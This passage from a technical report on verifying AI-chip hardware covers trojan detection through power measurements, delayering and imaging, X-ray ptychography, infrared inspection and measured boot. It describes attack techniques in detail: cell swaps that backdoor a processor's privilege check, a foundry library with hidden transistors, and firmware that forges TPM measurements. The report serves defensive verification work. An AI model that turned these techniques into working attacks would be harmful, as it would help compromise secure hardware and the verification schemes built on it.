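None of these methods can yet certify an unfamiliar chip by itself. They are best used as a cheap way to compare every delivered chip with dismantled samples and find any chips that differ from the rest.

The examiner should measure every chip in the delivery before choosing which to take apart. Some should be chosen at random and the rest for having the strangest measurements, since a destructive examination is most likely to find something in those. Measuring everything first also gives a better estimate of normal variation. The estimated standard deviation could easily be off by a quarter with ten chips, but only by a few per cent with a few hundred. If the measurements fall into two groups, the examiner should take chips from both.

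All measurements should use the inspector's own power supply, test board and probe mount, because a small change in voltage or temperature could hide a difference between chips or create one.

The examiner also needs to know the smallest trojan that the equipment would detect. For total power, the examiner can connect a resistor across the supply to add a known current, then reduce that current until the test no longer detects it. For regional measurements, the parties could order a few test chips with switchable currents like those in Aarestad's study. These tests would give a detection limit in microwatts for that design and laboratory, which is more informative than a percentage from another group's FPGA.

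According to Dubrova and colleagues, side-channel methods can usually detect trojans down to 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the design. Even at a ratio of 10,000, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors could hide a trojan of about 8 million transistors. In a security block of 40,000 transistors, the limit would be four. Instrument noise would probably prevent an examiner from detecting a trojan that small, and trojans made by altering transistor chemistry would still escape detection, but the difference in scale is a strong reason to measure a small, separate chip.

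## Taking sample chips apart and imaging them

Power and timing measurements can show that one chip differs from the others, but not what the difference is. To find out, the examiner has to open the chip and compare its circuits with the reviewed layout. An opened chip never works again, so the examiner can open only a sample and has to infer whether the rest match the layout.

### From a packaged chip to matched images

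After the whole delivery has arrived, inspectors should record every serial number and then draw the samples themselves, at random from the full set. A foundry that alters only some wafers (the silicon discs on which it prints many chips) may ship the chips from those wafers together, so samples taken from a single box could miss them.

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware and described the usual laboratory steps. Technicians dissolve a plastic package with acid, or mill off the metal lid that covers some packages with several dies. They often cut one chip across, which destroys it, to see what each layer is made of and how thick it is. They then strip the other samples one layer at a time, by chemical etching, polishing or ion bombardment, and photograph each layer before removing it. They have to keep the surface flat, and they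 have to stop at the right depth to avoid damaging the next layer.

Checking only the gates takes less work. The transistors lie beneath all the wiring, so technicians can reach them by thinning the silicon from the back, without removing the wiring. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) proposes a way to measure the remaining silicon based on how deeply an electron beam penetrates it. Images from the back show which standard cells the foundry placed, but little of the wiring above them. If a trojan only reroutes a wire in an upper layer, the examiner needs the full layer-by-layer process to find it.

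A scanning electron microscope covers only a small area at high magnification, so technicians photograph each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. *CRESS* (2026) gives a figure of up to 1,000 tiles. Software joins the tiles by matching their overlaps and lines up each layer with the next. To look for trojans, software then places the layout over the joined image, cuts out each cell's image and checks whether it looks like the cell type the layout specifies.

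Before that comparison, dust can hide parts of the circuit, and uneven etching can leave residue or eat away part of a layer, according to Karadağ and colleagues. They say perfect results require several samples of the same chip. The equipment can cost millions of dollars. Karadağ's team also tried to reproduce the main results of the 30 papers that had published their tools or data, and succeeded with seven. An examiner should therefore test the laboratory on a chip with known changes before relying on its results.

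There is also little published experience with chips as advanced as current AI chips. Among the papers on reverse-engineering chips that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, 39 did not name the manufacturing process. Another 40 did, and most of those covered processes between 180 and 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered FinFETs, the transistor type that followed around 2012 and that the H100 uses. None covered the newest type. A separate verification chip could use a 28-nanometre or older process, with which examiners have more experience.

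### The Bochum study

The best public test of this method is a 2023 study by researchers in Bochum, Germany, summarised in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team had both the layouts and the finished chips because one of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured in 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes.

The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished silicon, so one of them, Moos, altered the layouts instead. This produces the same kind of mismatch between chip and layout as a foundry trojan would. His colleagues searched for the differences without knowing what he had changed or where. They took several thousand images of the chips' lowest layers, and their software compared the cells one by one with the altered layouts.

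The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one at 90, 65 and 40 nanometres. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also wrongly flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. An analyst could look at 500 pictures in a day or two, so that number of false alarms is manageable.

The method did much worse on the 28-nanometre chip than its overall score suggests. Twenty-four of the changes swapped one standard cell for another, six on each chip. Dorschel and colleagues, who later reanalysed the images, report that the original method found only three of the six at 28 nanometres. That chip also produced 343 of the 496 false alarms.

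Endres Puschner, who led part of the team, called the results grounds for "cautious optimism". His colleague Steffen Becker suggested that a microscope built for imaging chips, used in a clean room, would give better results. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair or speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. An examiner's report should state how many cells are not visible in the images, because nobody has checked those.

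### Cells that look alike from the back

The Bochum team published its images, layouts and software, which allowed Dorschel and colleagues to investigate why the 28-nanometre chip was harder. The images may have been poor, which better equipment could fix, or some cells in the library may look alike.

They compared cells by their vias, the small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in images from the back. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 copies and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. They then scored pairs of cell types by the share of dots that matched. For example, two versions of an OR gate matched on 12 of 16 dots, for a score of 0.75. They compared only cells that do different things and have the same width, because a cell of another width wouldn't fit in the gap.

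In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells scored a perfect 1. Four paired an inverter with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth paired an XOR gate with an XNOR gate, which always gives the opposite output. The 90-nanometre library had one perfect match, also between an XOR and an XNOR gate. The 40-nanometre library had one between a cell that supplies a constant 1 and one that supplies a constant 0. In a verification chip, a constant like that might keep the test port closed, and swapping the cell would open it. The 65-nanometre library had no perfect match, but its closest pair scored 0.97.

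Dorschel and colleagues also built a new detector, which flags a cell if its dots fit another cell type better than the type in the layout. The table compares the two detectors on the 24 swapped cells.

| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
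| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new detector missed nothing. Dorschel and colleagues claim that it also reduced false alarms at three of the four sizes, but their table shows a reduction only at 90 and 28 nanometres. At 65 nanometres, the new detector mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. They recommend using both detectors, since the older one handled those images better. The 28-nanometre analysis took only about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of manual review.

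Look-alike cells may still be a risk despite the perfect score, because an attacker would choose swaps that are hard to see and the Bochum team hadn't. To test this, Dorschel and colleagues checked whether their detector would notice if each copy of the most similar cells were really its look-alike. For the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres, it missed a large share of the swaps.

They then used such swaps to design a backdoor for the Ibex, an open-source processor core. Two swaps between inverters and buffers at 28 nanometres, or three between XOR and XNOR gates at 65 nanometres, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. Any program could then read secret keys or get around secure boot. The attacker would not need to move any wires, because the connections of the swapped cells line up.

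Dorschel and colleagues tested these layouts in simulation but did not manufacture them. The backdoor is always on, so a tester could expose it with an ordinary program that asks for something it shouldn't have. The researchers say a version with a trigger would need significantly more swaps. Even so, such a small change is a serious problem for an examiner who relies on images alone.

The images cover only one cell library for each process. Dorschel and colleagues mention another group that found no identical via patterns in a 55-nanometre library, so some libraries may not have the problem. They expect the problem to get worse in smaller processes, but a single 28-nanometre library is weak evidence for that. They did not run electrical tests or power measurements on the swapped cells, although they doubt that such tests would catch a well-designed trojan.

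Stripping the chip from the front would help tell apart some gates that look similar from the back. For example, an inverter and a NOR gate at 40 nanometres may have visibly different wiring in the lowest metal layer. Front-side stripping would help little with the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nanometres, because their contacts are in the same places.

### Keeping look-alike cells out of the design

A designer can avoid the problem by telling the design software not to use the look-alike cells. For the 28-nanometre processor, Dorschel and colleagues banned the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. The circuit's area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%.

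The ban has to cover both cells in each pair. If the designer banned XNOR gates but kept the matching XOR gates, an attacker could still replace an XOR with an XNOR, because the foundry's library contains both. If the design used neither, any XNOR an attacker added would replace a cell that looks different. The parties need to do this analysis only once per library. They could include the ban in the chip's specification and check the netlist for banned cells before manufacturing.

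The analysis needs either images of a chip made with the library or the library's own drawings. Using the drawings is cheaper but requires trust in the supplier, which is usually the foundry. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a foundry could abuse that trust. The foundry gives the designer a library in which a buffer contains an extra transistor, connected so that it does nothing. After the designer has used this library to design a chip, the foundry replaces some of the buffers with an active version, in which a nearby signal controls the extra transistor and can force the buffer's output to 1.

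This would undermine a comparison of images with the layout, because the layout already contains the extra transistor. The main remaining difference would be where one input connects, which an image from the back might not show. The examiner would have to trace the wiring or find the extra transistor in the library beforehand.

Dharavath and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, with a 32-nanometre and a 130-nanometre library. They trained four machine-learning programs to tell infected designs from clean ones, but they were right only 24–40% of the time. This is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect, because the test may have been flawed. Guessing between two equally common answers would be right half the time, and reversing the worst program's answers would make it right about three-quarters of the time.

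The 32-nanometre buffer with the extra transistor was about an eighth larger than the normal one, so comparing the library with an independent copy is an easy check that could reveal it. The researchers recommend checking each cell's layout against its circuit diagram and recalculating its speed and power use with trusted software. They also suggest using open libraries whose cells have little spare room.

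### Can a microscope show altered transistors?

Becker's trojan for random-number generators changed only the doping of some transistors, and he assumed this would be invisible. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, by Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), showed that a scanning electron microscope or a focused ion beam can reveal the difference. Their method relies on passive voltage contrast, which engineers already use to find faults in chips. The beam charges each exposed contact, and the doping of the silicon underneath determines how easily the charge drains away. Some contacts therefore look brighter than others, as their slides show.

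They demonstrated this on a test chip they had made with an anti-copying technique that hides circuits the same way Becker's trojan does. The experiment shows that the difference is visible, but not that an examiner could find a few altered transistors among millions in a chip from an unfamiliar factory.

Cost is the bigger obstacle. The technicians have to expose the contacts just above the transistors. Dubrova and colleagues point out that these must be photographed at higher magnification than the wiring, and doubling the magnification quadruples the number of tiles. Doping-sensitive images could distinguish some of the look-alike cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect good ones of a whole chip to be costly and difficult to make. The surface also has to be very clean. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) reports that moving a sample through air between the ion-milling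 machine and the microscope contaminates it.

An examiner with a limited budget could limit this method to the random-number generator, its self-test and the circuits that store or use the signing key. The examiner would need a known-good pattern of bright and dark contacts for those circuits, and could get it from the reviewed layout. The rest of the chip would not be checked for altered doping, and the examiner should state this in the report.

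### How many chips to open

If a share p of the chips contains a trojan, the chance that one randomly chosen chip is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, that second number has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to open for a 95% chance of including one |
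|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A trojan in the only set of masks is in every chip, so one careful examination could find it. Catching an attacker who alters a tenth of the chips is still cheap, but each time the altered share shrinks tenfold, it takes about ten times as many samples. Baker and colleagues' replacement estimate implies a price of roughly $30,000 per H100, so opening 299 of them would destroy about $9 million worth of chips, and opening 2,995 about $90 million. A simple verification chip should cost far less, so most of the expense would be laboratory work.

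The formula assumes a large delivery. In a delivery of 1,000 chips with ten altered, 258 samples are enough, because each clean chip that the inspectors remove raises the share of altered chips among the rest. If 299 samples from a delivery of 100,000 all pass, the inspectors can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the chips are altered, but almost 1,000 could still be altered.

The formula also assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens. If dust or damage hid the trojan in half of the altered samples, the number needed to catch a trojan in 1% of chips would double to about 598. More samples don't help if the trojan swaps one cell for another that looks the same, because every sample will look normal. The laboratory would need a different kind of image or an electrical test.

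### One altered chip in the right place

A spy may need only one altered chip, like the single modified part in a group of AI chips that Harack and colleagues describe. If one chip in a delivery of 1,000 is altered, a random sample of 299 has a 29.9% chance of including it. Inspectors would have to open 950 chips to have a 95% chance of finding it, which would leave 50 chips to install.

An attacker who knows where each chip will go can put the altered one where it does the most damage. In a verification system, that might be the chip that combines reports from many others or the one that holds a shared key. If that chip undercounts or leaks the key, verification can fail even if the other 999 chips are clean.

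The inspectors can weaken this attack by deciding at random, after the delivery, which chip goes where. A single altered chip out of 1,000 would have a one in 1,000 chance of landing in the key position. To have a 50% chance of getting an altered chip there, the attacker would have to alter about half of the delivery, and five randomly chosen samples would then have a 97% chance of including at least one altered chip.

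The lottery doesn't help if someone can swap a chip after it. The inspectors would have to keep the chips sealed, watch the installation, and later check that the right chips are still in place. The Prover also shouldn't be able to move chips between positions without the Verifier present, even for maintenance. For the few most important positions, X-ray imaging or another method that leaves the chip working would be valuable because the inspectors could examine the same chip that is installed.

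### Making the scans faster

Scanning at high resolution is slow. With pixels 5 nanometres wide and one microsecond per pixel, imaging one layer of a 4-square-millimetre chip takes about two days. One layer of an H100, at about 814 square millimetres, would take just over a year, not counting the time to move between tiles. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips. Not every layer needs such fine pixels, but a single microscope would clearly be too slow for an AI chip.

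Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to image a chip in parallel. For a chip with 100 layers, technicians could take 100 copies, strip each down to a different layer and photograph them all at once. They could also scan the same layer of several chips at once, which they may need to do anyway to remove noise. Within one layer, an instrument could use many electron beams, or technicians could slice the chip vertically and scan the slices in parallel. Baker and colleagues note that some machines for making masks already have 260,000 beams. Those machines draw patterns, though, while an imaging instrument has to tell apart the electrons that come back from each beam.

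All of these options cost more, because they need more or better equipment and some destroy more chips. Stripping each copy to a different layer works well if the trojan is in every chip, because any copy will show the change, but it weakens the sampling if only some chips have the trojan. If 1% of chips have it and it is visible in just one layer, the inspectors would need to see that layer in 299 chips. If each chip provides an image of only one of its 100 layers, that takes 29,900 chips.

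Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. If the module takes up 1% of an H100, photographing one layer of it would take about four days instead of a year. Technicians can use the chip's layout to find the module, provided that someone has reviewed the layout. This approach suits the small security blocks in Ansari's proposal, but the inspectors should also follow every wire that crosses the module's edge to its other end, in case a trojan alters a count before it reaches the module. They could also photograph randomly chosen areas of each chip, picked only after delivery, so that an attacker couldn't rely on any part going unexamined.

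## Imaging chips with X-rays without taking them apart

X-rays pass through silicon, so inspectors could in principle image a chip's wiring and then install that same chip. They can't install a chip that has been polished down for imaging. Nobody seems to have X-rayed a whole modern chip this way yet. Researchers have made X-ray images sharp enough to show individual transistors, but only of a tiny piece cut from a chip. Scanning a complete chip in that detail would take far too long, and the radiation might break it.

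### How ptychography makes an image

Tomography is the method behind hospital CT scans. A machine sends X-rays through an object from many angles, and software combines the flat images into a three-dimensional one. To see a chip's wiring this way, researchers need much finer detail than a hospital scanner provides, and no existing X-ray lens is good enough, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Ptychography replaces the lens with a calculation. It works as follows:

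1. A narrow X-ray beam passes through one spot on the sample. The beam has to be coherent, meaning that its waves stay in step, like a laser's.
2. The chip's metal and silicon scatter the waves, which interfere with each other. A detector several metres away records the resulting pattern of light and dark.
3. A motor moves the sample by less than the width of the beam, so the next spot overlaps the last one. The detector records another pattern, and this continues until the spots cover the whole area.
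4. Software guesses the sample's structure, calculates the patterns it would produce, compares them with the recorded ones and corrects the guess, often hundreds of times.
5. The motor turns the sample slightly and the scan starts again. Tomography then combines the images from all the angles.

The overlap matters because a detector measures only the brightness of the X-rays, not their phase (the point each wave has reached in its cycle). Many different structures could therefore produce the same pattern. Two overlapping spots share part of the sample, so the software can reject any guess that doesn't fit both patterns.

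Only synchrotrons, which are building-sized particle accelerators, produce enough coherent X-rays for the sharpest images. Much of the work on chips has taken place at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute.

### Three scans at the Swiss Light Source

In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) describe how their team paid about $50 for an Intel Pentium processor made with Intel's 22-nanometre process, then cut a cylinder 10 micrometres wide out of it. The X-rays penetrated only about 30 micrometres, so they could not have crossed the chip from edge to edge. In 2017 the team published a three-dimensional image of the cylinder's wiring with a resolution of 15 nanometres.

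To avoid cutting the chip, the team used laminography, which tilts the flat chip so that the beam hits it at 61 degrees from the perpendicular. The beam's path through the chip is then only about twice the chip's thickness. The chip rotates like a record on a tilted turntable. In 2019 the team reported a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip made with a 16-nanometre process. *LamNI*, a paper on the instrument, gives its maximum scan area as 12 by 12 millimetres, which is large enough to cover many chips whole.

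As a test, the team put a small flaw into the design file for the lowest wiring layer and compared the file with the image. Levi and Aeppli call the difference immediately obvious. But the researchers knew where this single change was, whereas the Bochum team had to find 40 changes without knowing their locations. X-ray imaging has no comparable detection rate yet.

Tilting also loses some information because the beam never crosses the chip from certain directions. Specialists call this gap in the data the missing cone. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) reports that features along the chip's depth remained ambiguous even after 2,000 scans. An examiner should therefore check whether the images clearly show the vertical connections between layers.

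The third advance came in 2024, when the group reached a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process. The researchers had noticed that shorter exposures gave sharper patterns and concluded that the beam was wobbling. They replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, and software grouped the exposures in which the beam was in the same position. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that data collection took 40 hours.

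USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) presents this method as non-destructive, but only the scanned piece stayed intact. The researchers had cut that piece, less than 5 micrometres across, out of a chip with an ion beam, which destroyed the chip. An examiner could use the method instead of polishing a sample chip. Only laminography could leave a chip fit to install, and its best resolution is 18.9 nanometres.

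Even laminography may require some preparation. Technicians have to remove any packaging that gets in the way, and the silicon under the circuits can be hundreds of micrometres thick, too much for a beam that penetrates 30 micrometres. They can thin the silicon, which makes the chip fragile, or use higher-energy X-rays. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* describes imaging part of an uncut chip 2 millimetres square and 0.2 millimetres thick, with circuitry in only 20 micrometres of that thickness.

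### How long a whole chip would take

The Swiss group's 2024 method recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second. A resolution element is presumably the smallest cube the image can distinguish, here 4 nanometres on each side. That size is consistent with the 40-hour scan, which at 14,000 elements per second would have covered about 2 billion elements, or 130 cubic micrometres, enough for the pillar, which was just under 5 micrometres wide and 7 tall. If the elements were 2-nanometre cubes, a pillar of that width would have been less than 1 micrometre tall.

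A die of 100 square millimetres with circuitry 10 micrometres deep has a volume of 1 cubic millimetre. That volume contains 1.6 × 10¹⁶ elements, and imaging them all would take about 35,000 years. The table gives the times for smaller areas and brighter sources at the same depth and resolution.

| Area scanned at 4 nm | 2024 rate | 40 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² die | 35,000 years | 880 years | 3.5 years |
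| 4 mm² die | 1,400 years | 35 years | 7 weeks |
| Block 0.1 mm square | 3.5 years | 32 days | 3 hours |
| Block 0.02 mm square | 7 weeks | 31 hours | 7 minutes |

The factor of 40 is the expected increase in coherent high-energy X-rays from an upgrade of the Swiss Light Source, according to *SLS-2*. Physics Today similarly estimates that the upgrade could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour. Levi and Aeppli hope that brighter sources and better optics will one day provide the factor of 10,000. At the H100's density, a block 0.02 millimetres on each side would hold about 40,000 transistors, the upper limit for one of Ansari's security blocks.

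These speeds assume that the rest of the equipment can keep up with the beam. Kahnt, Sala and colleagues (2020) report in *First ptychographic X-ray computed tomography experiment on the NanoMAX beamline* that they had to reduce their beam at a Swedish synchrotron to 4% of its coherent strength because the detector couldn't count any faster. Moving the sample and reading out data also took about twice as long as the exposures, so a brighter source alone wouldn't have helped them much. They have since bought a faster detector.

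Accepting a coarser image saves more time. Doubling the size of the smallest visible detail cuts the number of elements by a factor of eight, and each element needs fewer photons. If resolution improves with the fourth root of the photon count, as Kahnt and colleagues assumed, doubling the detail size cuts the photons needed by a factor of 16. At 8 nanometres, imaging the 100-square-millimetre die would then take between 2,200 and 4,400 years at the 2024 rate.

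Imaging a small chip from an older process could become practical with a brighter X-ray source. At a resolution of 20 nanometres, a 4-square-millimetre chip would take between two and eleven years at the 2024 rate, but between three weeks and three and a half months with a source 40 times brighter. Nobody has shown that laminography can reach the 2024 rate. The 2019 instrument took 60 hours to scan a region 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 19 nanometres, and at that pace a 4-square-millimetre chip would take about 17 years.

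USC Viterbi quotes Levi as seeing "no real barrier" to offering chip images with sub-nanometre resolution as a service, after a few upgrades. This may be true for tiny regions, but any region contains 64 times as many volume elements at 1 nanometre as at 4. *In the News*, from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, describes a research programme that aimed to image a square centimetre in 25 days at better than 10 nanometres, which is more than 10,000 times faster than the 2024 method.

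### Faster scans and smaller machines

Using several beams can speed up a scan. *X-ray multibeam ptychography at up to 20 keV* (2024) describes scanning a microchip with 12 beams at once, with software separating the overlapping signals. It reports a resolution comparable to that of a single beam. But in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, who include the leaders of the 4-nanometre work, still said that such methods were too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to reduce scanning time and radiation by using the chip's layered structure.

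Imaging software that relies on prior knowledge of chips can mislead an examiner who is looking for a trojan. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* cuts scanning time by using the regular geometry that design rules impose. If software fills gaps in the data with what a normal chip would contain, it could leave an alteration out of the image. Inspectors should also test such software on chips with planted changes.

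Reconstruction has also improved. The usual method computes an image for each angle and then combines the images, so errors in one carry over into the result. *BeST* (Gruen, Paetzold and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a single three-dimensional model to all the patterns at once. It recovered the structure of a commercial microchip from data whose position errors had made the two-step method fail. Its headline speed is 30 minutes, compared with about 24 hours for another method, but that result comes from a scan of a foraminifer, a tiny shelled sea creature, made with a different X-ray technique.

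Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) resolved details smaller than 8 nanometres at the High Energy Photon Source (HEPS), a new synchrotron in China, in *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections*. They used a test chart, which is much easier to image than a chip with many layers of metal. The result still matters for an agreement between rival states, because each side could scan the same chip at a source it controls and compare the images.

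Laboratory machines would be more convenient than a synchrotron, but commercial ones typically have a resolution of only 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, achieved 75 to 80 nanometres on a chip made with a 130-nanometre process, using a modified electron microscope at NIST. The electrons hit a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, and the platinum emits X-rays that pass through the circuit to a detector. The scan covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, and their analysis suggests that two hours would have been enough. The same region had taken about 240 hours with their earlier detector.

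At two hours per scan, one machine would need almost four years for a 4-square-millimetre chip, though several could scan in parallel. The method also damages the chip. The researchers removed all but six of its circuit layers and thinned the silicon to 8.6 micrometres before adding the platinum. An earlier version, which Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) describe in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, left the region attached to the larger circuit but also needed the platinum layer.

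### Invisible changes and radiation damage

Ptychography measures the electron density of each part of the sample, so copper stands out clearly from silicon. Doping replaces only a small fraction of the silicon atoms and hardly changes the density, so a random-number generator whose transistors had altered doping would look normal. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, lists such changes as invisible to X-ray ptychography. He says the same of electron microscopes, though Sugawara and colleagues' experiment contradicts this. X-rays do show the wiring inside each cell, and at sufficient resolution this may distinguish some cells that look alike from the back.

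For inspectors who want to install a scanned chip, a more serious question is whether it still works. X-rays knock electrons loose in a chip's insulating layers, and the trapped charge changes how the transistors switch. No one seems to have published a test in which a chip returned to service after a ptychographic scan. Levi and Aeppli mention that too much exposure can deform a chip, and Aidukas and colleagues list radiation damage among the problems they want to reduce.

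In a 2020 experiment, Kahnt and colleagues sent about 9 trillion photons through 56 square micrometres of a nickel sample. By a rough calculation, silicon in the same beam would have absorbed roughly 500 million grays (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation). Ordinary commercial chips often begin to fail between 100 and 1,000 grays. Some modern circuits tolerate far more, but this dose is so high that inspectors should expect damage until tests show otherwise. A finer image would need an even higher dose.

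The parties could test whether scanning damages chips by scanning several spares, running the full set of functional tests and then operating them for months, because damage may shorten a chip's life without breaking it immediately. They should load the keys only after a scan, since radiation can change stored data. If the scanned chips fail, the parties could still use X-rays to examine samples without polishing them, but they would have to install chips that nobody has scanned.

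### Infrared light through the back

Sending a chip to a synchrotron also creates an opportunity to swap it. Huang, a hardware designer in Singapore, points out that strangers handle a chip mailed to the Swiss Light Source and back. His own method, IRIS, works on a chip already soldered to its circuit board.

Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary digital cameras can detect some of this light once their infrared filter is removed. Huang shone 1,070-nanometre LEDs at the back of a chip and used a modified consumer camera with a microscope lens to photograph the light reflected by the lowest metal layers. Each exposure takes several seconds because the silicon still absorbs much of the light and the camera is not very sensitive to it. An industrial tool for a similar job costs about a million dollars.

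The images show memory blocks, input and output circuits, and regions of ordinary logic. At best, each pixel was about 1.1 micrometres wide, but a logic gate in a 28-nanometre process is only about 0.8 micrometres tall. An inspector could therefore notice an extra memory block or a different die, but not a swapped cell or altered doping. A2's trigger would cover about six pixels by two, and nobody seems to have tested whether an inspector would notice it.

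Huang suggests combining IRIS with self-tests that are hard to fake. A trojan could pass a self-test by including extra circuitry that supplies the right answers. If the test depends on enough of the chip's internal state, this circuitry must also store that state and may become large enough to see. He estimates that a few bits of state would be enough in a 28-nanometre process, because the extra circuitry would take up several square micrometres. He did not test this rough estimate on a trojan, and a vendor who designs the self-test could leave a way around it.

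The method works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many modern ones do, and no heat sink is in the way. Inspectors could then photograph a verification chip when they install it and again at every visit, and compare the pictures. They would probably notice if someone had swapped in a chip with a different layout. Each visit would need only a camera, a lamp and a few minutes per chip.

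## Checking firmware, microcode and updates

A camera or microscope can show that a chip has the right circuits, but not which code it is running. Two verification chips with identical silicon can report different totals for the same work if someone has altered one chip's firmware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some verification features may need no new hardware, only firmware or driver updates to existing AI chips. That would avoid redesigning the chips, but anyone who can sign an update could also remove the feature after an inspection.

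A processor starts by running a short program, usually stored in read-only memory (the boot ROM). That program loads a larger one from rewritable memory, and the larger one loads the main firmware. Many processors also use microcode, which the vendor can patch, to control how the circuits carry out each instruction. Code that runs early can usually alter whatever loads after it, so the examiner should start with the first program.

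### Measured boot

Secure boot blocks unapproved code, whereas measured boot lets code run but records what it was. The record goes into a register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in many computers. Software can add to the register but can't overwrite it, and only a restart should clear it. Before each program hands over to the next, it hashes the next program and sends the hash to the TPM, which calculates

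new value = hash(old value, next component)

In a toy version of this process, simple arithmetic replaces the real hash. Each step multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the next component's fingerprint and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. If the register starts at 0 and the three components have the fingerprints 17, 42 and 8, it goes to 17, then 64, then 73. If someone alters the second component and its fingerprint becomes 43, the register goes to 17, 65 and 3. With a real 256-bit hash, nobody can work out what to add later to get back to the expected value.

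To check the device, the Verifier sends a random challenge. The TPM signs the challenge together with the register value, and the device sends a log of everything it loaded. The Verifier repeats the calculation from the log, checks that the result matches the signed value, and compares each entry with a list of approved components.

The examiner should also check which register each entry went into. *Measured Boot*, a manual page from the open-source firmware project coreboot, shows a sample log with entries for the processor's microcode and the firmware region of Intel's Management Engine. The Management Engine entry goes into the register for data that changes between starts, so a Verifier would have no fixed value to compare with that register.

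A matching hash only identifies the code. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) stress in *AMD SEV-SNP* that a device running a backdoored program will produce a valid report of that program's hash. Somebody still has to review the approved versions for backdoors.

### When the first program is corrupt

Under plain measured boot, the first program supplies its own fingerprint, because no program runs before it to take one. In the toy example, a corrupt first program can send the fingerprints 17, 42 and 8 no matter what it loads. The register still ends at 73, and the TPM signs it. Baker and colleagues liken this to Thompson's compiler, which hid its own backdoor.

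In *BIOS Chronomancy*, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop. They changed 51 bytes of the first program, which then sent the TPM the measurements of clean firmware. The TPM then signs the false record, according to a summary carried by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. A second implant survived when the researchers overwrote the infected firmware with a clean copy. Every first program of this kind that they had seen was in rewritable memory.

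An attacker can also exploit the way the TPM resets, without changing the first program. Han (2018) described how to record the measurements from a clean start and replay them into a TPM that lost its register values when the computer went to sleep.

To fix this, Butterworth and colleagues made the first program that runs check itself against a clock. The program computes a checksum over its own code, and to fake the result an attacker needs extra instructions, which take extra time. This check detected both implants. A Prover that controls the chip's clock speed could try to hide the delay, so an examiner would need an independent clock.

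Processor makers moved the starting point into hardware. Under Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot, code from the manufacturer checks the first program's signature. According to coreboot, Intel also designed a mode that would measure the first program, but nobody deployed it. A signature check shows that the holder of the key approved the code, so it gives little assurance to a Verifier that distrusts the holder.

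The chip must also run the same copy that it checked. The talk *TOCTOU* ("time of check to time of use") described a way to change firmware after Boot Guard had verified it. A Prover that owns the circuit board could replace the memory chip with a device that supplies clean code on the first read and altered code on the next. A verification chip should therefore copy the code into its internal memory, check that copy and run it from there.

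### Reading the boot code from the silicon

Baker and colleagues propose stripping down the chip and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first-stage boot code. Inspectors can then rely on that code to measure the rest of the firmware. Even without a scan, they say, attestation should detect less sophisticated tampering.

A factory stores each bit of a ROM either as a connection that is present or absent, or as a difference in doping. The parties should specify a ROM that uses connections, because ordinary images of the layers show them, while seeing differences in doping requires the charge-sensitive imaging that Sugawara and colleagues demonstrated. Inspectors also need the reviewed layout to work out which position corresponds to which address.

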